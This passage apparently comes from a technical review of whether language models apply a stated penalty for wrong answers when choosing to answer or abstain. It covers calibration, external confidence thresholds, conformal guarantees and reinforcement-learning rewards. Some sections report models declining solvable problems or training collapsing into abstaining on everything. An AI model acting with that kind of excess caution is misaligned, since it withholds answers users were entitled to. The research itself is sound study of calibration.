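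Whether a model answers depends on both its confidence and its cut-off, the lowest confidence at which it will answer. Suppose a model does not use the stated penalty and has a fixed cut-off of 0.7. If its confidences in four answers are 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, it gives the first two and withholds the others. If an experimenter steers its confidence down by 0.15, it also withholds the second, which shows that confidence affects abstention. A warning to be careful might have the same effect by raising the cut-off to 0.9. But raising the stated penalty from 1 to 9 would not change which answers the model gives, even though the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

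Removing a cautionary clause from Kumaran's second prompt lowered abstention overall, but verbal confidence still predicted the decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness. Wang and colleagues found that their models barely reacted to the penalty, and that abstention hardly changed even when they explicitly told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

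One likely obstacle is that a model's internal confidence signal may not be on a probability scale. Moon notes that P(True) can't be read as a chance of being correct until someone recalibrates it on questions with known answers. A model might rank its answers well but have no signal value that corresponds to "75%". It would then have no way to place the stated threshold on its own scale, a step that words such as "careful" don't require.

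Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B compute confidence automatically while generating an answer, then retrieve it when asked. If the tendency to commit to an answer forms at the same point, as it seems to in Gemma 4, it may reflect a cut-off learned in training. This is more speculative, because prompts that state a penalty usually do so before the model answers, so the penalty could still have an effect.

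The cut-off is not fixed in every model. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Some prompts said that one answer carried a high risk, and all three models shifted their decisions in line with the stated risk. But the models could not abstain. The study also compared prompts that stated a high risk only with prompts that stated none, so the models may have responded to a general cue to avoid the named answer. A test with two sizes of risk would show whether they respond to the amount.

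The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested seem to respond to the size of the penalty, since they abstained more at a confidence threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. Their average scores don't show whether the answers they withheld only at 0.9 were the ones they were least sure of. If the models were calibrated and followed the rule, those answers would have been right between 75% and 90% of the time. An experimenter could check this by asking the same questions again without allowing abstention.

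## Can models apply a penalty when they are given the probability?

A model that answers too often under a heavy penalty may be overestimating its chance of being correct, or it may estimate that chance well but fail to act on it. Both lead to the same final decision, so to tell them apart, experimenters do part of the task for the model, such as supplying the probability, and check whether it can do the rest.

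Suppose a model has to say when a bridge opened, and the prompt sets a penalty of λ = 3. Following the rule takes five steps:

1. Produce a candidate answer, such as 1932.
2. Estimate the chance that it is right, say 0.7.
3. Turn the penalty into a threshold: 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75.
4. Compare the two numbers. Here 0.7 is below 0.75.
5. Act on the comparison by replying "I don't know".

Instead of using the threshold, a model can check whether the expected score of answering is above zero. Here the expected score is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2.

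Four experiments all require the model to compare and act, but they differ in how many of the first three steps it must also do itself.

| Experiment | Candidate answer | Chance of being right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon's probe | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |
| Wu and colleagues' gamble | Not needed | Supplied (1 in 4) | Left to the model |
| Wu and colleagues' chained prompts | Left to the model, as a separate request | Left to the model, as a separate request | Left to the model |
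| Wang and colleagues' extra instruction | Left to the model | Left to the model | Left to the model |

### Comparing two stated numbers

For each of 50 questions, Moon showed a model the answer it had given when he forbade abstention. He told it a probability that this answer was correct, trying seven values from 20% to 95% for each question. The prompt also stated the threshold, worded as in his main experiments. The model had to choose one letter to give the answer or another to abstain, and Moon recorded the probability it assigned to giving the answer.

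Moon's measure of responsiveness compares thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%, a compliant model should answer under the lower threshold and abstain under the higher one. At 20%, 40% and 95%, its decision should stay the same. Moon takes the average fall in the probability of answering at the first four levels and subtracts the average fall at the other three, so a general increase in caution doesn't raise the score. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0.

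The 12 small checkpoints averaged 0.037 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.039). When Moon removed the question and told the models only that they had a candidate answer to a quiz question, the average rose to 0.182.

A low score can exaggerate the failure if a model shifts gradually from abstaining to answering as the stated probability rises. For example, a model with cut-offs in the right places would score only 0.22 if it shifted so gradually that it still gave the answer a third of the time when the stated probability was 60% and the threshold was 75%. Moon therefore also estimated the stated probability at which each model was equally likely to give the answer or abstain.

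For the released OLMo 3, this point was 55% at t = 0.5, 64% at t = 0.75 and 68% at t = 0.9. It rose, as it should, but by 13 percentage points while the threshold rose by 40. For the released Tulu 3, it moved the wrong way, from 11% to 5%. According to Moon's fitted curve, Tulu 3 was more likely than not to answer even when the prompt put its chance of being right at 20% and the threshold at 90%.

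Some models may have discounted the probability stated in the prompt. Moon estimated how much weight each model gave to the stated probability and to P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. A weight of 1 on the stated probability means that P(True) had no effect.

| Model family (three checkpoints each) | Responsiveness with the question | Responsiveness without it | Weight on the stated probability |
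|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 0.04 to 0.09 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.51 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| SmolLM3 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.42 to 0.51 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.35 to 0.57 |

If the prompt gives a probability of 60% but a model's own estimate is 95%, a mixture of the two could justify answering at a threshold of 75%. The low scores of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 therefore don't show that these models can't compare two numbers. Tulu 3 did much better when the question was left out, which suggests that its own judgment of the answer had interfered, but Moon used only one prompt for each combination of probability and threshold in that version. OLMo 2 hardly responded to the stated probability at all, so little can be concluded from its weights.

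OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated figure and still barely applied the threshold. This is the best evidence in the study that a model fails at the comparison itself, though Moon says only that the result is consistent with such a failure. One reason for caution is that he read each model's choice from the first letter of its reply, so the models had no room to write out a comparison.

### Two models that responded to the stated probability

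Moon gave the probe to eight other open models, using 20 questions each. Qwen3 14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. Larger models did better within each family he could compare. Qwen3 rose from 0.15 at 8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 14 billion, and OLMo 2 rose from 0.01 at 7 billion to 0.25 at 32 billion. He did not test frontier models, which might do better.

This did not carry over to the models' decisions about their own answers. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only 3.4 percentage points in Qwen3 14B and 2.6 in Phi-4.

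Overconfidence could explain why these rises were so small. Qwen3 14B stated a confidence of at least 90% for 87% of its answers, and Phi-4 for 95%. Even if they had abstained whenever their stated confidence was below the threshold, abstention could have risen by at most 13 points for Qwen3 14B and 5 for Phi-4. But stated confidence can't explain how often the models abstained. Phi-4 declined 38% of the questions at t = 0.5, although it stated a confidence below 90% for only 5% of its answers, so something else must have caused most of those refusals.

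### A gamble with the same payoffs

Wu and colleagues also removed the need to answer a question, but they left the models to work out what the payoffs implied. Their prompt describes four identical boxes, one with a prize inside. The model can open a box or leave them all closed, and the prompt lists the points for each outcome. They wrote 100 versions of the prompt, with doors, curtains or playing cards in place of boxes, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

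At λ = 8, the models refused 97–100% of the gambles but only 5–22% of the GPQA science questions. The 22% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and seems to come from one wording of the prompt, since its average over three wordings was at most about 13%. At λ = 0.25, where opening a random box is slightly favourable, the models refused 2–8% of the gambles.

In a later version of the paper, Wu and colleagues read 100 replies about gambles and 100 about exam questions. The models calculated an expected value in 95 of the gamble replies but in only 4 of the exam replies, all four times correctly. In the other 96 exam replies, they made an intuitive judgement. In one reply, a model stated a confidence of 0.95 with a penalty of 8, then argued that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain, although the expected score of answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = +0.55.

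The payoffs make the gamble easier than it looks. In all six conditions, a model could decide correctly by refusing whenever the loss for an error is bigger than the prize for a right choice. The written calculations suggest that the models did more than this, but a prize of 2 points with a loss of 1 would be a better test. The threshold would then be one third, so the model should refuse even though the prize is bigger than the loss.

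These results look much better than Moon's version without a question, but the models were larger and could calculate before choosing.

### Asking for one step at a time

Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary skills but don't combine them unprompted. To test this, they split the task in two ways. With a "stepwise" prompt, the model gives an answer, a confidence figure and a decision on whether to submit the answer, all in one reply. With "prompt chaining", it does this over three separate requests. In the first, the model only answers the question. In the second, it is given the question and the letter it chose, and states its confidence. In the third, it is also given that confidence figure and the scoring rule, and decides whether to submit the answer.

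The stepwise prompt made little difference on GPQA at λ = 8, where the average score went from −3.47 with the ordinary scoring prompt to −3.43. Chaining raised it to −1.31. The table shows each model's results and its scores at λ = 0.125, where it should never refuse. The last column is the share of chained replies at λ = 8 in which the model calculated an expected value.

| Model | λ = 8, ordinary scoring prompt | λ = 8, chained | λ = 0.125, no scoring rule | λ = 0.125, chained | Calculated expected value |
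|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.21 | −0.05 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.50 | −0.41 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.72 | −2.13 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −3.62 | −1.18 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −4.51 | −3.13 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | −4.27 | −0.97 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 10% |

GPT-4o seems to apply the penalty when it gets the steps separately. It avoided most errors at λ = 8 without refusing too much at λ = 0.125. Its chained scores imply that it answered at least 28% of the questions wrongly at λ = 4 but at most 7% at λ = 8. If it was overconfident throughout, its accuracy and calibration error imply an average stated confidence of about 0.81. That is between the thresholds for the two penalties, 0.80 and 0.89, so a model following the rule should switch from answering to refusing on many questions between λ = 4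 and λ = 8.

GPT-4o mini also improved greatly at λ = 8, but it rarely calculated an expected value and lost more than half its score at λ = 0.125. Much of its gain probably came from refusing more often regardless of the penalty. An experimenter who tested only high penalties would have mistaken the extra refusals for use of the rule.

Chaining can also change the confidence estimate. On MedQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 81% of questions, so overconfidence could add at most 19 percentage points to its calibration error. The error was 48 points with chaining, up from 20 with the stepwise prompt. The model must therefore have been badly underconfident on many questions. Underconfidence raises the score under a heavy penalty when a model would otherwise answer too often, so the gain from chaining doesn't measure the effect of better expected-value reasoning alone.

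All six models scored below zero on GPQA at λ = 8, so each would have done better by always refusing. A correct calculation doesn't help much if the probability it uses is too high.

### Telling models to use their confidence

Wang and colleagues tried a simpler intervention that used a single prompt. Their ordinary prompt already asked for a confidence figure, and they added an instruction to use that figure to decide whether to answer, and to abstain "to avoid the penalty" if it was not high enough.

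With the instruction added, abstention, regret and the match between decisions and stated confidence followed nearly the same curves as before, and average confidence hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' tendency to answer rather than abstain is deeply ingrained and that simple prompting can't override it.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the models probably did not merely fail to realise that their confidence was relevant. But the prompt never stated the threshold, so a model still had to work out how much confidence was enough at each penalty. The prompt also kept the request to "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged models to answer. Wu and colleagues' chained prompts avoid this pressure because the model has already given its answer when it decides whether to submit it.

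On GPQA Diamond at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano with the ordinary prompt stated an average confidence of 0.68 but nearly always answered, so its decisions matched the rule on only 0.5% of questions. On GSM8K, its average stated confidence of 0.81 was also below the threshold, but about 97% of its answers were right, so following its stated confidence would have slightly lowered its score. The model may have acted on a better estimate than the one it stated, or it may simply have answered everything.

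### Whether reasoning helps

A model can use reasoning to carry out all five steps before it replies, but it may not do so. Wu and colleagues asked models to reason before answering in their ordinary scoring prompt, and the models still rarely calculated an expected value.

Models trained to reason at length did little better when they received the whole task at once. On GPQA at λ = 8, o3-mini scored −1.69 without the scoring rule and −1.74 with it, while DeepSeek-R1 improved from −1.68 to −1.41. Chaining, which divides the task for the model, raised o3-mini's score to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's to −0.23.

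With the stepwise prompt at λ = 4, both reasoning models scored about −2.7. A model must get at least 68% of the questions wrong to score that low, but both got about 70% right without the scoring rule. A problem with how the replies were formatted or graded seems more likely than such a large drop in accuracy, so these scores are poor evidence about stepwise reasoning.

Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without its thinking mode, and their results suggest that thinking improves the model's estimate of its chances of being correct but does not lead it to act on that estimate. On GPQA Diamond at penalties of 10 or more, thinking cut the calibration error from 13 to 7 percentage points and lowered average stated confidence from 0.89 to 0.83. Yet the share of decisions that matched the rule fell from 24% to 16%. If the model answers almost everything in both modes, lower stated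 confidence means that more of its answers break the rule.

### Where the decision goes wrong

The models probably fail at different steps. OLMo 3 was given both the probability and the threshold but barely used the threshold, so it fails at comparing the two or acting on the comparison, at least when it can't write anything first. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 could use a stated probability to some extent. Their trouble with their own answers may come from overconfidence or from not using their confidence when they decide whether to answer.

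GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could perform the last three steps (turning the penalty into a threshold, comparing the probability with it, and acting on the result) when the prompt separated them from the question. They therefore fail under the ordinary prompt mostly because they don't start the calculation, and the losses that remained after chaining come largely from overconfidence. In Wang and colleagues' study, these three steps can't be separated because the models had to do them all in one reply.

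In the gamble, some large models could work out what a penalty implies when that was their only task. None of these experiments includes a real question where the prompt gives the probability of being right but not the threshold, so it is unclear whether the models would apply the penalty there. Such a test would show whether the obstacle is converting the penalty into a threshold or estimating the chance of being right.

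## Is it better to let the model decide or to apply the threshold from outside?

If a model has useful information about which of its answers are right but doesn't apply the stated penalty, a developer can have it answer every question and use a separate program to release only the answers whose confidence score is above the threshold. In most comparisons, this external threshold scores better than self-abstention, where the model decides whether to answer. But much of the gain can come from answering less, and the gain can disappear when the type of question changes.

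### Ranking answers and choosing a cut-off

External thresholds come from selective prediction, the study of predictors that may decline some cases to make fewer errors on the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a predictor as two functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to release it. They judge the pair by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its risk, which in the simplest case is the error rate among released answers. Their analysis covers problems in which a perfect classifier exists. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the framework to image classifiers by adding a release rule to an already trained network.

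The release rule lets through only answers with a confidence score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off step by step traces a risk–coverage curve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 65 right, and a program releases the answers in batches of 20, starting with the most confident.

| Answers released | Right in the latest batch of 20 | Right in total | Error rate | Score per question at λ = 3 |
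|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 19 | 5% | 0.16 |
| 40 | 17 | 36 | 10% | 0.24 |
| 60 | 14 | 50 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 80 | 10 | 60 | 25% | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 65 | 35% | −0.40 |

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways a developer can choose the cut-off: set a maximum error rate and release as many answers as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer an error target because the costs of errors and refusals are often hard to state, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver.

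A developer who knows the penalty should not use an error target. At λ = 3 the threshold is 0.75. After the first 40 answers, only 70% of the next batch are right, so the program should stop at 40. A developer who turned the threshold into a target of "at most 25% errors" would release 80 answers and score 0, the same as releasing none. The first 40 answers are so accurate that overall accuracy is still 75% after the program adds 40 more that together lose points.

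### An external threshold, step by step

The curve requires only a score that ranks answers correctly. Comparing the score with a stated threshold also requires it to be a probability. Moon gets one in four steps:

1. He tells the model never to abstain and records its answer.
2. In a new chat, he obtains P(True) for that answer, averaged over both orders of the options "true" and "false".
3. He recalibrates the score on questions with known answers, using isotonic regression. This method finds the best-fitting curve from scores to actual accuracy that never goes down as the score goes up.
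4. A program releases the answer if the recalibrated probability is above t.

For example, if P(True) is 0.9 but only 62% of the labelled answers with scores near 0.9 were right, the recalibrated probability is 0.62. The program releases the answer at t = 0.5 and withholds it at t = 0.75.

The first three steps don't use t, so the answer and its probability are the same at every threshold. A question declined at one threshold is therefore also declined at every higher one, so raising t can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged.

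None of this guarantees a better score. Suppose 100 answers all have a recalibrated probability of 0.8, but only 50 are right. The program releases all of them at λ = 3 and scores −1 per question, then withholds all of them at λ = 9 and scores 0. Coverage falls as the penalty rises, as it should, but at λ = 3 the program scores worse than if it had withheld every answer.

### Using stated confidence as it is

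Wang and colleagues tried a simpler version that needs no labelled questions. After each model had answered and stated its confidence, they applied the threshold λ/(1 + λ) to that confidence without calibrating it. The table shows normalised utility on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | Model's own decisions | Threshold on stated confidence |
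|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| Gemma 3n | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The threshold improved every model's score, by 0.31 to 0.69, but all ten still scored below zero. Wang and colleagues take the gains as confirmation that the models' confidence is often useful and that the models fail to use it. The gains alone can't establish that, because withholding every answer, regardless of confidence, would have improved each model's score more.

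GPT-5-nano is the clearest example. Its mean stated confidence was 0.506 and its calibration error was 0.479, so if it was overconfident throughout, only about 3% of its answers were right. With so few right answers, it could do little better than abstain on everything. Applying the threshold had nearly the same result because the model rarely stated a confidence above 0.9.

Gemini 3 Flash had a different problem, which was overconfidence. By the same calculation, about 39% of its answers were right, but its stated confidence averaged 0.888, and too many wrong answers cleared the threshold. Its score of −0.169 means that the program released wrong answers to at least 17% of the questions. Recalibration could have helped, because the model's confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a program dropped the least confident answers one at a time, the accuracy of the remaining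 answers would average 53% over the whole process, compared with about 39% for the full set.

On the easier GPQA Diamond questions, the same threshold at the same penalties brought three of the ten models just above zero, with scores of 0.002 to 0.007. The gains are small partly because a right answer earns at most 0.09 at these penalties, while a wrong one loses at least 0.91. A developer facing such a heavy penalty therefore has little to gain from releasing answers.

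### Using recalibrated P(True)

Moon compared his recalibrated threshold with his most cautious prompt, the one with the "I abstain" line, on the same 500 short factual questions. The figures are averages over his 12 small checkpoints, and the gains are measured on the reward scale.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, "I abstain" line | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| Answered, external threshold | 46% | 17% | 4% |
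| Accuracy, "I abstain" line | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy, external threshold | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| Gain over always abstaining, "I abstain" line | 0.025 | 0.008 | −0.005 |
| Gain over always abstaining, external threshold | 0.092 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Gain with perfect selection | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.047 |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold scored 0.067 points per question higher than letting the model decide (95% interval 0.049 to 0.082), and it scored higher for each of the 12 checkpoints. The advantage probably came from answering more questions, since the two policies were about equally good at choosing which questions to answer when they answered the same share.

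The two policies differed little at the stricter thresholds. The difference at t = 0.75 was 0.004, with an interval that included zero. At t = 0.9 it was 0.006, and Moon calculates that changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would erase it. The external threshold captured 39% of the possible gain at t = 0.5, 10% at t = 0.75 and 2% at t = 0.9. P(True) seldom identified answers that were almost certain to be right, so the program could safely release few of them.

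Applying the threshold from outside worked much better than letting the models decide under the original wording. At t = 0.75, where always abstaining scores 0.75, the four released models scored 0.53 to 0.69 when they decided whether to answer and 0.755 to 0.781 with the external threshold.

Two larger models were exceptions. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.833 with its own decisions and 0.826 with the external threshold, nearly a tie. OLMo 3.1 32B scored 0.785 with the "I abstain" line and 0.757 with the threshold. A model's own decisions can therefore match or beat a threshold on P(True), although this comparison used 500 questions and has no intervals.

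### Labels and changed question types

These results depended on recalibration. When Moon applied a threshold of 0.75 to P(True) without recalibrating it, the average score was 0.650, well below the 0.75 for always abstaining.

He tested how many labelled questions recalibration needs on the released OLMo 3 7B. With 100 labels, the score at λ = 3 was −0.042 on the penalty scale, so the model would have done better by abstaining throughout. The score rose to +0.023 with 200 labels and +0.036 with all 2,540, so a few hundred labels gave most of the benefit at this threshold. At λ = 9, the score was still slightly negative (−0.016) with all 2,540 labels.

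A few hundred labels are practical to collect for many uses, but the labeled questions have to resemble the ones the model will answer. In Moon's main comparison, each question's probability came from a curve fitted to other questions in the same set. He then fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At t = 0.75, the program released 29% of the answers and scored 0.066 below always abstaining. The formula coverage × (accuracy − t) implies that only about 52% of the released answers were right, although every one had a recalibrated probability above 75%. The "I abstain" line scored 0.071 higher on the same questions.

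In the other direction, the curve fitted on PopQA was too cautious for TriviaQA, but that error did much less harm. The external threshold still beat the line by 0.104 at t = 0.5, and there was no clear difference at t = 0.75. A developer can't count on the error being on the cautious side. The two sets also differ in topic, difficulty and popularity, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the errors.

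The curve preserves the order of the P(True) scores, so the new questions from PopQA affected only where the cut-off fell. Fitting the curve to labelled PopQA answers would have given a better cut-off and left the ranking unchanged.

Choosing a prompt on old questions can fail in the same way. Moon used the TriviaQA labels to pick the best of three policies for each checkpoint: the original wording, the "I abstain" line, or always abstaining. At t = 0.75, the line was picked for 11 of the 12 checkpoints, and the selected policies beat the transferred threshold on PopQA. At t = 0.5, the original wording was picked for ten checkpoints, and the selected policies scored 0.062 below always abstaining, while the transferred threshold scored about 0.01 below. The line did well on both sets mainly because the models answered few questions with it.

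### Thresholds with guarantees

With more labels, a developer can choose a cut-off that comes with a statistical guarantee. Geifman and El-Yaniv sort labelled examples by confidence and test a series of cut-offs. For each one, they count the errors above it and calculate the highest true error rate plausible given that count. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network got about 6.5% wrong when it classified everything. They used about 5,000 labelled images to choose a cut-off meant to keep the error rate at or below 1% with 99.9% probability. With that cut-off, the network classified 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

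The same calculation indicates why strict thresholds need so many labels. If all n labelled answers above a cut-off are right, the highest plausible error rate b satisfies

(1 − b)ⁿ = δ,

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, n must be at least 29. In Moon's study only 4% of answers cleared the threshold at t = 0.9, so finding 29 of them would take about 725 labelled questions, and more if any of the 29 were wrong.

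Conformal prediction is another way to get guarantees from labelled data. *Context-Aware Conformal Prediction for VLM-Based Driving Scene QA* describes it as returning a small set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A system can then abstain when the set has more than one answer. (Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for how often the set contains the right answer, not for the share of questions answered.) The guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, and the method can fail much more often on rare but dangerous driving scenes. It also assumes that future questions resemble the labelled ones, so it wouldn't have kept Moon's threshold reliable when he moved from TriviaQA to PopQA.

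*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to the error rate among released answers. This rate is hard to control because raising the cut-off can increase it. If nine of ten released answers are right and a higher cut-off removes one of the nine, the error rate goes from 10% to 11%. The paper analyses a rule that picks the lowest cut-off meeting the error target on the labelled data. It derives a bound on accuracy from how stable this choice is when the data change slightly.

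If the error target is 1 − t, such a guarantee means that the released answers have an accuracy of at least t, so the policy scores no worse than always abstaining. None of the models tested on Humanity's Last Exam met that standard. But the lowest cut-off that meets the target also releases answers that lose points, like the 80 answers that score 0 in the example above. A developer who wants the highest score should still compare each answer's probability with t and use the guarantee as a safety check.

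In *CAP*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) object that conformal methods normally apply the same risk level to every input, although uncertainty varies between questions. They propose abstention policies that adapt to the context. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues combined conformal prediction with explicit options to abstain on medical multiple-choice questions. They found that even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain.

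### Thresholds without labels

Some developers have no labelled questions. Moon cites *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), which reports that, for deciding when to abstain, uncertainty signals obtained without labels are competitive with a labelled dataset.

Such signals can rank answers, which is enough to release, say, the most confident 40%. But without labels, a developer can't use them to find the score at which accuracy reaches 75%, and should therefore trust the order of the scores more than their values. Wang and colleagues' threshold on stated confidence also needed no labels, and its results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest how badly an uncalibrated scale can misplace the cut-off.

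### Cost, and what each approach reveals

Self-abstention takes less computation for a single question because the model sends one reply, which is short if it declines. Moon's external threshold requires a full answer even when the program will withhold it, plus two short checks to obtain P(True). It also requires access to the model's output probabilities, and Wang and colleagues note that some commercial services restrict this access. Stated confidence doesn't require these probabilities, since the model can write it in the same reply as the answer.

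A developer can avoid generating answers that would be withheld by asking beforehand whether the model knows the answer. But checking a finished answer seems to give better information than predicting whether one will be right. Moon's figures for OLMo 3 7B imply that, on the penalty scale, a recalibrated threshold on the prediction scored about 0.05 points per question lower than one on P(True), the check on the finished answer, at t = 0.5, and about 0.02 lower at t = 0.75.

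Applying the threshold externally takes fewer model calls when the penalty varies. A program can store one answer and one probability and reuse them for every user, whether an error loses that user one point or nine. With self-abstention, the model needs a new prompt and reply for each penalty. Wang and colleagues' experiment lacks this advantage because they collected answers and confidence separately at each penalty. Either could have changed with the prompt, so their method doesn't guarantee that coverage falls as the penalty rises.

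The two approaches also test different things. An external threshold tests how much information a confidence score contains and whether its scale is right. Self-abstention tests whether the model uses such information when it decides whether to answer. If a system with an external threshold answers less as the penalty rises, the program that applies the threshold causes the change.

A model could do better by deciding for itself than with an external threshold, because it may use information that its confidence score leaves out. This may be why GPT-5-nano's own decisions on GSM8K scored slightly higher than a threshold applied to its stated confidence. Moon also notes that when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty, those models beat an external threshold at high penalties.

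## Can training make a model follow the penalty it is told?

With an external threshold, a separate program decides whether to answer. Researchers have also tried to train the model to make this decision itself, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing. A three-way reward instead uses the scoring rule from the prompts: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer.

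Researchers can use the three-way reward in two ways. They can keep the penalty λ fixed for a whole training run, which produces a model specialized for that penalty, and repeat the run for each penalty they care about. Or they can vary λ between questions and state it in the prompt, so that a single model has to learn to use the stated value. Only the second method can show that training teaches a model to follow a stated penalty, because a model trained with a fixed λ may be just as cautious whatever penalty is in its prompt.

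### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version of this training Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, with a separate run for each penalty (0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20). In these puzzles, every character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from what the characters say about each other.

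With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%. These models declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they were not abstaining at random. (A figure caption in the appendix gives error rates of 10–15% for penalties of 10 or more. That conflicts with the main text, which reports under 1% for λ = 10 and more than 99% accuracy on the puzzles this model answered.)

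At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. The λ = 10 model nearly did the same. Around step 80 of training it declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it declined only about 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The first four columns of the table show the results as percentages of 2,538 problems. The last two columns show how many right answers each model lost for each error it avoided, compared with the model in the row above, and how many it should have lost under the rule.

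| Training penalty (λ) | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right answers lost per error avoided | Range under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48 | 0.08 | 11.44 | – | – |
| 1 | 87.61 | 6.13 | 6.25 | 0.2 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 85.78 | 8.16 | 6.05 | 9 | 1 to 2 |
| 5 | 81.81 | 12.96 | 5.23 | 4.8 | 2 to 5 |
| 10 | 62.85 | 34.39 | 2.75 | 7.6 | 5 to 10 |

Under the odds form of the rule, moving from λ = 5 to λ = 10 should remove answers whose odds of being right are between five to one and ten to one, so the ratio of correct answers lost to errors avoided should be between 5 and 10. Correct answers fell by 18.96 points and errors by 2.48 points, a ratio of 7.6. The ratio is in the expected range for three of the four steps. It is outside the range for the step from 1 to 2, but errors fell by only 0.2 points there, which makes the ratio very uncertain. The comparison is rough because training also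 changes which problems a model can solve, and two separately trained models may decline different problems for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

Mohamadi and colleagues scored every MATH model at every penalty. The model trained for a given penalty scored highest at only three of the five penalties. At penalties of 2 and 5, the model trained for the next lower penalty scored higher, by 0.004 and 0.010 points per question. The researchers chose which training step to report using the same 2,538 problems they used for scoring, so the scores may be slightly too high.

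Some of the caution on the puzzles was excessive. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles on which the λ = 10 model was especially selective. The model trained without a penalty solved two of them on every attempt, but the λ = 10 model declined them 72% and 69% of the time. In one reply, the λ = 10 model followed the reasoning that had led the other model to the solution, then gave up one step before the end.

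### How training can end in constant abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a three-way reward can lead a model to stop answering altogether. They treat the decision as a gate. The model answers with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns an average of m = (1 + λ)q − λ points. The expected reward is σ(v) × m, and its slope with respect to v is

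σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × m.

Training adjusts v in proportion to this slope. The factor before m is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. In the second case, training hardly changes v, even on questions where answering would gain points.

Many training runs include a safeguard against drift, called a KL anchor. It subtracts points when the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model, which answered nearly everything. The anchor should therefore pull the answer rate back up. But Che and colleagues show that its pull on v is proportional to

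σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)) × (v − v₀),

where v₀ is the original value. It contains the same shrinking factor, so the anchor weakens just when the model needs it.

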